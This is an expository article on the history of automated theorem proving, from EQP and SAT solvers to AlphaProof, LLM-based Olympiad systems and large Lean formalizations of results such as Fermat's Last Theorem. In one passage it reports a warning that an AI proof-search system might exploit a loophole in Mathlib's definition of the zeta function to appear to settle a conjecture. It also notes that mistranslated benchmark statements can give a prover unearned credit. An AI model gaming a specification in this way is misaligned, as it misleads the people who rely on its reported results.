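In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If + stands for "or" and − for "not", the first two equations say that order and grouping make no difference to +. The third is

−(−(x + y) + −(x + −y)) = x

It holds in Boolean algebra. If x is true, both terms inside the outer parentheses are false, and the outer "not" makes the result true. If x is false, one of the two terms is true, so the result is false. Robbins wanted to know whether, conversely, every system that obeys the three equations also obeys all the other laws of Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the problem, and *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) notes that he gave it to graduate students and visitors.

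William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins problem in October 1996 with EQP, a program he had written to reason about equations. EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. Marciszewski's *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (1997) ranked the result among the most important events in automated reasoning. The blogger hardmath123 writes in *Meet the Robinson* that EQP ran for about eight days and used some 30 megabytes of memory.

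McCune supplied the three equations and built the rules about order and grouping into the program, so it did not waste time rearranging sums. Mathematicians had also shown that it was enough to prove that every such system contains two elements x and y with x + y = x. EQP derived this from the equations without further help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the program's part as "invaluable assistance", which seems too modest, because mathematicians knew what was enough to prove and still could not complete the proof. If a machine wins by supplying the decisive steps, EQP has a strong claim to have proved the Robbins conjecture before any human did, some thirty years before RH.

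### Boolean Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

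They used a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make every clause in a list true or proves that there is none. Each number gets a variable that is true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, one requiring at least one of the three to be red and the other requiring at least one to be blue. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to color the numbers up to 7,825, but the solver doesn't check them one at a time. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, which may force the colors of other numbers. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records a new clause, which resolution could also have produced, so that it doesn't try the same combination again.

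Heule and colleagues first simplified the problem by leaving out any triple with a number that appears in no other triple, since that number can always be colored last. Their program then split the rest into a million subproblems and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. The splitting depended on human judgment. They estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor hours with standard settings, but adjusting a few constants by hand reduced this to about 35,000.

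The coloring up to 7,824 takes a second to check. To show that none exists for 7,825, the solver produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program verified. Few people could download that much, so the published certificate is a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the full proof. The final step is easy to follow. Every valid coloring up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one color and 625 and 7,800 the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. Showing that those four numbers must have those colors takes billions of cases, and Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They chose the encoding and tuned the search, but none of them knew the argument before the machine produced it.

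### Why search could not reach the Riemann hypothesis

In principle, resolution could have proved RH. Since RH has a proof in Lean, it follows from set theory with the inaccessible cardinals described earlier. A program that systematically combined clauses, starting from those axioms and the negation of RH, would eventually have reached the empty clause.

The obstacle is that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred. The shorter of the two Lean proofs of RH has about 76,000 lines. Even with two options per line, the number of combinations would have nearly 23,000 digits. This estimate is crude because a line is not a single choice and a good program reuses its intermediate results. Better strategies reduce the number of options at each step,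 but the number of sequences still grows exponentially. According to the lecture notes for Temple University's *3203. Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, resolution programs spend most of their time on steps that contribute nothing to the final proof.

The problems that computers had solved had features that RH lacks. EQP started from three equations, but a search for a proof of RH would have had to start from set theory or a library of a million lines, with a vast number of facts to combine. The Pythagorean search was enormous but finite, and each choice of color quickly forced others. There is no such limit on the objects that a proof of RH might use.

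A proof may also need concepts that do not appear in the theorem. Plain resolution only rearranges the symbols it starts with, which can make even obvious facts very hard to prove. One such fact is that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that the length of a resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially with n. Stephen Cook had already found short proofs using what Heule and colleagues call the extension rule, which lets a program introduce a new symbol as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. But the rule permits any abbreviation, so it adds possible steps without helping the program choose among them.

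Useful definitions in number theory are much less obvious than abbreviations. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes whenever its first term and its step have no common factor other than 1. The statement mentions only whole numbers, but to prove it he invented the L-functions that now bear his name. Nothing would have led a blind search to try them before countless useless alternatives. Until language models began to suggest steps, mathematicians had to choose which definitions to use.

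## How language models came to write proofs

A language model predicts how a text continues. If its training text includes enough mathematics, it can also predict a plausible next step in a proof. This helps with the problem that defeated resolution programs, because a search that tries a few likely steps at each point can go much deeper than one that tries every legal step. But a plausible step is often wrong, so something has to check it. Some systems write their proofs in Lean and use its responses to guide the search. Others reason in ordinary language, as mathematicians do, while further copies of the model look for mistakes. These systems translate the result into Lean only at the end, if at all.

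### A proof in Lean, one step at a time

People usually write longer Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. Lean displays the current goals, which are the statements that still need a proof, along with the facts available for proving them. Each tactic changes the goals, and the proof is complete when none remain. Here is a proof that for every natural number n there is a larger even number:

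```
theorem larger_even (n : Nat) : ∃ m, n < m ∧ m % 2 = 0 := by
  refine ⟨2 * n + 2, ?_⟩
  constructor
  · omega
  · omega
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and m % 2 is the remainder when m is divided by 2. The goals change as follows:

| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | ∃ m, n < m ∧ m % 2 = 0 |
| `refine ⟨2 * n + 2, ?_⟩` | n < 2 * n + 2 ∧ (2 * n + 2) % 2 = 0 |
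| `constructor` | n < 2 * n + 2 *and, separately,* (2 * n + 2) % 2 = 0 |
| `omega` | (2 * n + 2) % 2 = 0 |
| `omega` | none |

The first tactic sets m to 2n + 2. `constructor` splits the remaining "and" statement into two goals, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, proves both.

Only the choice of 2n + 2 takes any thought. If a model began with `omega`, Lean would return an error, because that tactic can't pick a value for m. If the model chose 2n + 1 instead of 2n + 2, Lean would accept the step and leave a goal containing (2 * n + 1) % 2 = 0, which is false. Lean rejects an illegal step at once but doesn't flag a legal step that leaves an unprovable goal, so a search program needs another way to tell which branches are worth pursuing.

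### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced a program of this kind, AlphaProof, in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how it works. A neural network reads the current goals as text and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. Lean runs the tactics. The program discards those that fail, merges those that lead to the same goals, and makes each remaining result a branch of a tree. It then decides which branch to extend by giving each tactic a score, which is roughly

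γ^(T − 1) + c × P × √N / (k + 1)

T is the estimated number of steps needed if the program uses this tactic, and γ is a fixed number below 1. If γ were 0.9, the first term would be 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof and about 0.35 for one with eleven steps to go. P is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has passed through this point, and k is the number of times it has tried this tactic. The second term favors tactics that have a high probability but have rarely been tried, and c sets the weight of this term. A bad choice such as 2n + 1 may score well at first, but its score falls as the attempts that follow it fail.

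When a tactic splits a goal, as `constructor` did, every part needs a proof. AlphaProof works first on the part that looks hardest, because if it can't prove that part, time spent on the others is wasted.

The network began as an ordinary language model, trained on code and mathematical text. It then learned from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a set of goals with the tactic a person had used. After that, it learned by reinforcement. AlphaProof attempted problems, and the steps of each proof that Lean accepted became new training examples. From these, the network learned to suggest such tactics sooner and to estimate better how many steps remained. The program learned nothing from attempts that ran out of time. It was penalized one point for each tactic, to encourage short proofs.

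Training of this kind improves the system's guesses, so it needs less search. The fully trained AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, with 300 rounds of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

### Eighty million practice problems

A program that teaches itself chess can start every game from the same position. A theorem prover needs a new problem each time, and people had written far too few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million of them into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then spent practicing on them. (A TPU is Google's own AI chip,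 and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

The translator learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had put into Lean by hand. AlphaProof checked a new translation against the expert version, where one existed, by trying to prove the two equivalent. Before the 2024 IMO, the translator correctly translated 60 percent of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first try, so many of the 80 million statements must be wrong.

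Mistranslations hardly matter in practice problems. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and AlphaProof was assigned at random to prove or disprove each one. A translator that failed to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, might produce the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, and AlphaProof could learn from refuting it.

In a test, however, a program can get credit for a problem it hasn't solved if the problem was mistranslated. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of contest problems in Lean, that found systematic mismatches with the original problems. Hubert and colleagues corrected their own copy of the set after finding that some statements had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved.

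### Training on variants of one problem

If AlphaProof could not solve a problem by searching, it trained on that particular problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, including special cases, generalizations, analogous problems and intermediate results that might help. A copy of AlphaProof then tried to prove the variants along with the original. Each variant it proved became training data, so the network gradually adapted to that kind of problem.

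The method is effective but takes a lot of computing power. On 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7 percent with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, and 58.3 percent with an average of 500 TPU-days of training on variants. It solved over 70 percent of the problems in both number theory and algebra, but only 20 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

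### Whole proofs and lemmas

A model can also write a whole proof before Lean checks anything. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes how to train a model to do this. The model writes a group of proofs for the same problem, Lean checks them all, and the training program compares each result with the group's average. If four of 32 proofs pass, training makes those four more likely and the others less likely. If all pass or all fail, no result differs from the average, so the comparison favors none of them. This is presumably why the training set included only problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries.

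Harmonic, an AI company, combined planning with search in a system called Aristotle. According to the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), a language model writes a proof in ordinary language, then rewrites it as a series of lemmas, or intermediate results, with very short proofs. It translates each lemma's statement into Lean, and a tree search like AlphaProof's tries to prove them. If the main theorem is still unproved, the model keeps the lemmas that worked and replaces or adds others. The system also retrains on its own attempts between rounds.

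Lemmas shorten the search for a proof. With ten possible steps at each point, finding a hundred-step proof could mean searching 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, but splitting it into ten lemmas with ten-step proofs reduces the total to about 10¹¹. The hard part is finding the right lemmas, and language models can draw on a huge amount of ordinary mathematical writing to do this.

Lean in turn exposes errors in the plan. In one of its IMO drafts, Aristotle wrongly claimed that a sequence that goes down at one point must keep going down. The mistake is easy to miss in prose because people call both kinds of sequence "decreasing". Aristotle repaired the argument while turning it into Lean and kept the main idea.

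### Reasoning in ordinary language

Before answering, some language models write a long draft in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Scientific American (2025) reported that a few months before the 2025 IMO, three people at OpenAI set out to train a model that could think for hours and write proofs. They did not use Lean. Google DeepMind also entered a model that reasoned in ordinary language.

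NVIDIA later built a similar system from its own Nemotron models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it writes, grades and revises proofs. Three versions of the model write 384 proofs of a problem, following eight sets of instructions. One set tells the model to start with lemmas, for example, and another tells it to look for counterexamples. Two of the versions then grade every proof eight times each. If no proof gets full marks all 16 times, the system returns the best 16 proofs to the models with criticisms, and the models write 192 revisions. The system repeats this for up to eight rounds.

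Adding proofs by a different version helped more than adding proofs by the same one. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled the number of proofs by a single version from 128 to 256 for each of 30 practice problems, the system accepted a proof for only one more problem. When they instead added 64 proofs by another version, at about the same cost, it accepted proofs for two more problems, and the quality of the best proofs rose much more.

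On a sample of 300 proofs, the rule that all 16 judgments must agree accepted about 1 percent of those that a separate jury of AI models considered wrong, but rejected 81 percent of those the jury considered correct. Accepting proofs with 14 full marks would have let through 17 percent of those the jury considered wrong. The stricter rule makes sense because the search ends when a wrong proof is accepted, and a correct proof that is rejected can still come back in the next round.

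Even so, models trained on similar material can miss the same error. The model graders gave full marks to one practice proof even though a counterexample refutes its conclusion. At the 2026 IMO, both the model graders and the outside jury put Nemotron's total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30.

Developers can also run copies of a model as agents, which use tools, save notes and work over many sessions. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes agents that solve problems, review one another's work and collect what they learn in a shared wiki. With this setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 251 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, a test from the Lean community. Without the setup, it solved 112. The agents also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of Lean versions of problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. AlphaProof had solved 56 percent of a sample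 of these, with 500 TPU-days for each problem.

The last step is translation into Lean. In *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model solves the problem in ordinary language, a second states the problem and answer in Lean, a third compares that statement with the original, and a fourth writes the proof. If Lean rejects the proof, the third model also checks whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the code. In one case the first model had arrived at π⁷ instead of π⁶, which rewriting the code could not fix, so the problem went back to that model.

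The comparison is included because Lean can't detect a mistranslated statement. A language model makes the comparison, so Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate".

### Cost, reliability and reach

Finding a proof now takes less computation in ordinary language than in Lean. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each IMO problem it solved in 2024, after 180,000 TPU-days of preparation that was useful only for Lean. Nemotron found all six of its 2026 submissions in 1,464 GPU-hours, or about 61 days on a single chip, and had four complete solutions within 76 minutes. This comparison is rough because the chips differ and AlphaProof is two years older. Much of the difference probably comes from better general-purpose models, whose training computation is shared with their other uses.

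Lean is far more reliable. A proof it accepts needs no jury, and a person only has to check the statement and the axioms. The Harmonic team points out that checking a long prose proof can be almost as hard for a human as writing it. The difference matters less for a two-page Olympiad solution than for a proof that would take an expert months to read.

How much mathematics Lean can handle depends on its library, Mathlib. When Google DeepMind developed AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked many of the definitions used in Olympiad geometry. Many geometry problems were therefore impractical to state in Lean, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, had to handle them. Experts also failed to state one of the 2024 combinatorics problems in Lean on their first day. A model working in prose doesn't have this difficulty, so the strongest arrangement is to find the argument in ordinary language and then check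 it in Lean.

### The Olympiad as a common measure

The IMO is a shared test for both kinds of system and has new problems every year. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

| Year | System | Result | Time | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 points, silver level | Two to three days for each AlphaProof solution | Formal |
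| 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 35 points each, gold level | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Five of six problems, gold level | Announced 12 days after the exams | Formal |
| 2026 | Nemotron | 30 points, gold level | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia | 42 points each | Fixed limit, after the human exams | Written proofs |

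In 2024 AlphaProof had considerable help from experts, who translated the problems into Lean but did not supply the answers. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed 500 candidates and AlphaProof tried to refute them. On two of the problems it eliminated at least 98 percent of the wrong guesses within ten minutes each. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems it attempted, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The two systems' combined score was one point short of gold.

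A year later, very different methods reached the same level. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Harmonic all solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes whole Lean proofs and revises them until Lean accepts one, also reached gold level. Harmonic still translated the problem statements by hand, a step that the models working in ordinary language did not need. Five human contestants still did better, with perfect scores.

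Formal systems did even better on the 2025 Putnam that December. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems and that a newer Seed-Prover solved 11.

AI models achieved their first perfect IMO scores in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, had achieved one. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human intervention and that the organizers graded its answers. Seven of the 666 human contestants also received full marks.

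AFP also quotes an investor, Deedy Das, who tried the problems on four other AI models and reported 42 points for each. Results were more mixed in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which tested five models and gave no credit for a proof with an important step missing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, but the less advanced models failed on Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs as agents. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 20.7 points with its developer's own coding agent and 32 with AutoFyn. An Olympiad score therefore depends on the software around the model and the computing budget, as well as the model itself.

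### What contest problems leave out

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a solution that a well-trained teenager can find in a few hours. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis had such a solution, or even whether it was true. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI model solved only six of the ten unpublished problems in the First Proof test in June 2026, a month before the perfect scores. AI systems have since settled famous open problems, so the gap has narrowed quickly, but the Olympiad scores alone could not have shown that.

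An Olympiad problem also comes with most of the concepts needed to solve it. Aristotle did introduce some definitions of its own. For a 2025 problem about functions on the whole numbers, it defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1 and used it in several lemmas. The definition was sensible, but it takes one line and only combines readily available ideas. Dirichlet's L-functions were much further removed from the question about primes that led to them.

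A contest solution is short enough to rewrite from scratch, but in a proof of thousands of lines, a badly chosen early lemma can spoil months of work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested Aristotle on a long project by giving it a research paper on a problem of Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham to formalize. The paper already contained the argument, but after 40 hours Aristotle had written 751 lines and left gaps at the two deepest points. LeanMarathon's own system of agents, built for long projects, completed the formalization in 8,513 lines. An earlier version had stalled at 12,910 lines with 26 gaps, so organizing the work better made the proof both shorter and complete.

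Hubert and colleagues regarded building theory as the main step beyond AlphaProof. Contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, but research mathematicians keep adding new ones, and reinforcement learning against a proof checker gives little guidance on which to add. Lean accepts useless definitions as well as good ones. A definition is rewarded only if it helps to complete a proof during training, so a concept that became useful decades later would get no reward.

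## Turning known mathematics into formal proof

To formalize a known proof, people define every object in it and fill every gap until a proof assistant accepts the whole argument. Readers hardly notice many of these gaps. A geometer may write "without loss of generality, put the ball's center at the origin", and nobody objects, because moving a figure doesn't change its shape. In a formal proof, someone has to show that nothing in the statement depends on where the figure is.

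Until recently, a major theorem could take a team years. By 2026, AI agents could do comparable work in days.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used for stacking cannonballs, which fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years until, as Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), they became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared in 2006, although the referees had not completely certified it. In 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof formally.

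The formal statement concerns balls of radius 1. It says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r from 1 upward, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centers. Dividing the first term by r³ gives π/√18, or about 0.74, which is the density of the cannonball pyramid. The second term allows for effects at the sphere's surface, which matter less and less as r grows. Hales's team chose this version because it avoids any general theory of volume, so a reader has fewer definitions to check.

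As Hales made the 1998 proof more explicit, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space into cells, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. This shortened the text but made the calculations longer.

The project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture ended in 2014 with about half a million lines of code, after an estimated 20 work-years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project corrected hundreds of small errors, the most serious of which was in the original proof's hardest estimate. Each new concept also needed its own library of lemmas. The main part of the proof runs on a laptop in about five hours, but the inequalities took some 5,000 processor hours because the proof assistant derives even the result of a multiplication by logical rules,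 which is far slower than ordinary computer arithmetic.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The next landmark began with a theorem that Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen had proved about what they call liquid vector spaces. It lets mathematicians study much of analysis, the theory of limits and continuous functions, with the methods of algebra. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but he was not entirely sure of the proof. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) quotes a remark that he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof.

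Johan Commelin, who later led the formalization with Adam Topaz, worried that he would spend two years on it and people would then say they already knew the theorem was true. Quanta (2021) reported that he therefore asked Scholze to vouch publicly for its importance. Scholze published the challenge on 5 December 2020. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the finished proof on 14 July 2022, 19 months later.

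About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part. They often stated the properties an object needed, wrote proofs using only those properties, and constructed the object afterward. In a prose proof, the reader would have to remember which objects still had to be constructed and check that the reasoning was not circular. Lean did this automatically, so people could work on separate parts without understanding the whole.

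A dozen people working full time for 19 months would have spent about 19 work-years, close to Flyspeck's total. Many of them presumably worked on it only part-time, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, formalizing a difficult theorem by hand continued to require a large team.

### How the Riemann hypothesis got into Mathlib

Stating RH in Lean took much less work but still required a good deal of mathematics. In 2020 Gomes and Kontorovich wrote an equivalent statement using the alternating series 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wanted the zeta function itself in Mathlib, along with Dirichlet's L-functions and their main properties.

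Loeffler and Stoll followed one of Riemann's proofs of the equation that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). It begins with the theta function, the sum of e^(πin²τ) over all integers n. This function has a symmetry that relates its value at τ to its value at −1/τ, and an integral turns that symmetry into the equation for ζ. To prove the symmetry, they first had to extend Mathlib's Fourier analysis, the theory of breaking functions into waves. The line counts in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* add up to about 8,500 lines of code, which include a proof of Dirichlet's 1837 theorem on primes.

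Loeffler's first announced version of RH stated that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that it failed to exclude s = 1, where Mathlib's value for ζ is only a placeholder. Nobody had chosen this value or worked out what it was. It arose because Lean treats 1/0 as 0, so the term 1/(1 − s) in the construction of ζ became 0 at s = 1, and the rest of the formula determined the value. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

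After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll showed that the number is

(γ − log 4π)/2

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the first version had been correct by luck. The current definition excludes s = 1 explicitly. They warned that an AI system searching for proofs might exploit such an oversight and appear to settle a famous conjecture. Schiller confirmed that the 2026 proof of RH uses Mathlib's definition unchanged.

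### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem was a far larger task, because Andrew Wiles's proof depends on much of modern number theory and geometry. In 2024 Buzzard began leading a community effort to formalize it, with a five-year grant. The plan for the first phase alone was 86 pages long. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days.

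Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, ran the project. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. They produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. The result was the largest Lean proof up to that time, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

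Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. Peng then moved the work to a platform his group had built, which Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a theorem using lemmas that nobody has proved yet, and each of those lemmas becomes a separate task. The theorem's proof is complete once every lemma is proved. Statements never change, so Lean doesn't have to recheck everything that depends on a lemma whenever somebody rewrites its proof.

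The agents can also correct one another. On an earlier project, one agent relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent then added a missing condition, and the revised lemma completed that part of the argument.

Claude wrote nearly all the code for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the argument came from Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof. Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

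Buzzard compiled the proof himself and wrote about it under the headline "Anthropic has beaten me to it", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He told Anthropic that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", but The Next Web reports that he also thought we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. These views are compatible because mathematicians had accepted Wiles's theorem for three decades and Claude used a known route to it.

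### How far the cost has fallen

| Project | Completed | Time | Who wrote the code | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 11 years | 22 authors | 500,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | 19 months | About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists | — |
| Zeta and L-functions | 2025 | — | Two mathematicians, building on others' work | 8,500 |
| Textbook on combinatorics | 2026 | 7 days | 30,000 AI agents | 130,000 |
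| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 2026 | 13 days | Six AI agents, run by two people | 151,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 11 days | Dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher | 13 million |

Formalizing the combinatorics textbook cost about $100,000, or 77 cents a line. The other textbook, on methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty, cost about $400, or roughly a quarter of a cent a line. Chen and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the first figure is a metered price for computing and the second is the price of two monthly subscriptions. The later agents also had both better models and a better platform, and the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to each.

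Lines of code are also a poor measure of mathematical content, because AI models can be extremely wordy. The first Lean proof of RH is more than 200 times as long as the second, which establishes the same theorems. At Flyspeck's average of 25,000 lines per work-year, the formal proof of Fermat's theorem would have taken 520 work-years, but it is safer to compare the 11 days with the years that Buzzard's project expected to need.

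A large project does not always require a company's computers either. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem, a forerunner of Helfgott's result, states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

Checking that a formal statement means what its author intended is harder to automate. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43 percent of the statements an AI system had proved were faithful to the originals. On their platform, people check only the goal, the definitions and the most important lemmas. An AI model that has not seen the original translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. The statement of Fermat's theorem was little trouble to check because Mathlib already contained it.

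### Checking zeros in Lean

Easier formalization also made it possible to redo part of the search for counterexamples to RH inside Lean. In November 2026, a week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, shared the announcement of a Lean proof that RH holds up to height 10⁸. That range contains 248,008,025 zeros, according to *A systems theoretic look at the Riemann zeta function* (2026).

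The proof consists of over six million files and 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines. Compiling it took more than 240,000 processor hours on the Cirrus supercomputer, or about one hour per thousand zeros. Platt and Trudgian's program had averaged about 1.6 million zeros per processor hour and checked them up to a height 30,000 times as great. As theHigherGeometer wrote, the result was "never in doubt", and the achievement was in engineering. Lean adds certainty, because nobody has to trust that Platt and Trudgian's program has no bugs.

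The 240-million-line check of the first 248 million zeros is also far longer than Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the whole hypothesis, which covers infinitely many zeros.

### Why a new proof needs a library

A mathematician can cite any published theorem in an ordinary paper, but only formalized theorems in Lean. If an argument needs anything else, the mathematician must either formalize it or include it as an assumption in the theorem's statement.

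Three results from 2026 differ in how much of the proof was checked in Lean. In August, *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) gave a Lean proof about the zeta function as defined in Mathlib, with no extra assumptions. (A zero is simple if it counts only once, unlike the double zero of x² at 0.) In September, *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) proved that at least that share of the zeros are distinct, but its Lean version assumed several steps, so Lean confirmed only that the theorem follows if those steps are correct. A month later, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) proved such steps in Lean as well, which was possible because it extended a library that had already derived several standard tools from Mathlib, including a formula linking the zeros to the primes.

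By September 2022, Mathlib had grown to 99,058 theorems from 275 contributors (Brasca, *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, 2022), but it contained only a small part of what the 2026 proof of RH would need. That proof depends directly only on Mathlib, so Claude and Alpöge had to supply everything else. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) counts 8,322 files in Mathlib and about 21 times as many in the release. Writing this at Flyspeck's pace would have taken people centuries of work.

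By November 2026, it had become practical to check very long arguments. Twelve referees had given up on checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture, but a kernel can work through millions of lines. Finding a proof of RH was a different problem, because the agents had a published proof of Fermat's theorem to follow and there was none for RH.

Formalization can still help with the search. Anthropic reports that when Claude works on new results, it uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical experiments. These partial proofs can expose a false lemma before other work depends on it, but someone first has to think of the lemma.

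## Open problems that AI has solved

A research result is a proof of something nobody had proved before, so neither an Olympiad solution nor Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem counts. The research results that AI produced before November 2026 are the best evidence of how close AI was to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

This definition also leaves out AI's solutions to problems that people had recently solved. In the First Proof test, for example, four AI systems together solved seven of the ten problems, according to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. Another example is a conjecture by Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi, who expected that for any n numbers, the sums of pairs, the products of pairs, or both would take nearly n² different values. Four mathematicians disproved this for real numbers in 2026. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture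 over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) then reported that a public OpenAI model could do the same in seven out of eight trials. The model was released before the human proof, so someone could have used it to get the result first.

A result can also be new without being important, since some problems are open only because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that mathematicians sort by significance. Specialists already cared about all of the problems below.

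### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, every grid point has 16 others at distance √65 from it, such as those 8 across and 1 up or 7 across and 4 down. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, each point away from the edge is at distance 1 from 16 others, which gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising, but very slowly.

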